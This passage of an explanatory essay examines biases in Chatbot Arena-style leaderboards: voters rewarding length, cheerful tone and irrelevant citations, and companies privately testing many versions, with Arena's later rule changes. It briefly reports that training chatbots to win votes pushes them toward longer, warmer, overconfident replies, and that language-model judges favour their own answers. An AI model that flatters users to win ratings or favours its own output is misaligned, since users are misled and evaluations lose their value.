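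Arena later used a language model to classify the tone of replies and added tone and emoji to its style correction. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The classifier's instructions defined neutral as calm, factual and straightforward, which is how many people would want a chatbot to answer a medical question. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. As with length, a cheerful tone may go along with better answers, so the 64% doesn't measure the effect of tone alone.

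Given these results, training a chatbot to win votes is risky because it could easily push the chatbot towards longer, warmer and more confident replies. OpenAI found something similar when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to its reward signals.

### Citations that support nothing

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on assistants that search the web, suggests that links to sources often don't help voters tell accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Citations that supported the claim they followed raised a reply's chance of winning, with a coefficient of 0.29, but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. A reply that wrongly tells the husky's owner that a few grapes are fine could therefore gain nearly as much from links to three general pages about dogs as a correct reply gains from links to veterinary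 advice.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that source quality mattered little to voters. When both replies in a Search Arena vote cited news, the outlets' quality ratings, their political leanings and the number of citations had no significant effect on the vote. Length was still the main factor associated with winning.

By contrast, *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised replies whose citations didn't match the reference list. Length still had a large effect there,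 shifting the estimated win rate by 21.4%.

The difference probably comes from who votes and what they ask. Somebody with a question about research literature is more likely to open a paper, or to know it already, than somebody comparing two answers about a news story. Voters can also spot a mismatch between the text and the reference list in the answer itself, but they have to read a web page to find out that it doesn't support a claim. A developer who wants votes to reflect accuracy should recruit voters who know the subject, or show voters what each source contains.

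Using language models as voters introduces a different bias. Arena reported in September 2026 that models acting as judges preferred their own replies 70% more often than people did.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Even if every vote were well informed, developers could still select the results that look best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises LMArena for letting a few preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. It names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, a company that tested ten versions raised its best score by about 100 points. Tests on the real leaderboard also showed gains, even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

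In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replies that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, a policy it published in March 2024. It also objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. In one disputed case, two entries of the same model scored 1069 and 1054. That 15-point gap is ordinary noise, because the margins of error are about 20 to 27 points.

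Some arithmetic shows why the two estimates differ so much. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the ten versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 11 points for a model that wins about half its votes, so the best of ten identical versions would gain only about 17 points by luck. A gain of 100 points is possible only if the versions really differ in how much voters like them.

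If they do differ, LMArena has a point when it says the company has simply found its best model. But the best model for voters may be the one with longer, more cheerful replies. Collecting new votes after release removes the luck but not any advantage from appealing to the voters' tastes, because the new voters have the same tastes. For a reader who cares about accuracy, that advantage is the more serious problem, and it would remain even if every company tested the same number of versions.

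The two sides also disagree about the effect of training on Arena data. LMArena gives companies the conversations from tests of their unreleased models. The critics claim that training on Arena data could improve a model's performance by 112%. LMArena replies that this result comes from a fixed set of 500 questions, with a language model judging the answers, and doesn't describe performance on the live leaderboard.

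### The rules in late 2026

Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allow companies to test several versions of a model before release. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a score, and a score based on votes collected before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule would cover a case like the experimental Llama 4, but a company can still test ten versions and release the one voters like best without breaking the rules.

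Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many smaller fixes. Since July 2025 the company has limited the number of votes it counts from very common prompts and filtered out conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it started correcting for a tendency to favour the reply on the left in some of its votes. Arena now also publishes the range of ranks that each model's margin of error allows, so a model in third place might have a range of first to eighth.

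The style correction isn't the default on every leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the style-corrected ranking as the text leaderboard's default in late October 2026. On the search leaderboard, Arena switched the default to uncorrected votes in August 2025 because style seemed to affect votes differently there, and said it would study the difference. It therefore helps to check which version of the search ranking is shown, especially since irrelevant citations seem to win votes there.

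Arena added a check on facts in July 2026, saying that people can't easily judge whether claims are correct and that checking them by hand is slow. It now takes a random sample of votes, assesses the claims in the replies and offers a ranking that combines human preference with factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as agreement with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. At launch, the ranking covered text and search, and users had to switch it on in the filters.

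Most people will look at the default ranking, so companies still have more reason to compete for votes than for accuracy. Arena also has commercial interests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year and that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. This doesn't show that payment affects any score, but it makes Arena's release of its ranking code and part of its data more valuable, because outsiders can use them to check the results.

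A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, occasionally asks people who are already chatting with one model to compare its reply with one from a randomly chosen model. These voters may be more careful because they needed answers to their questions, but their votes still don't show whether they checked anything.

Arena's factuality ranking is a weighted average, so it has the same problem as the comparison between K2R and ordinary retrieval. Popularity can offset a model's false claims, and a different weight could change the ranking. A developer choosing a model for a pet-health service would need its separate factuality score on health questions to enforce a minimum level of accuracy.
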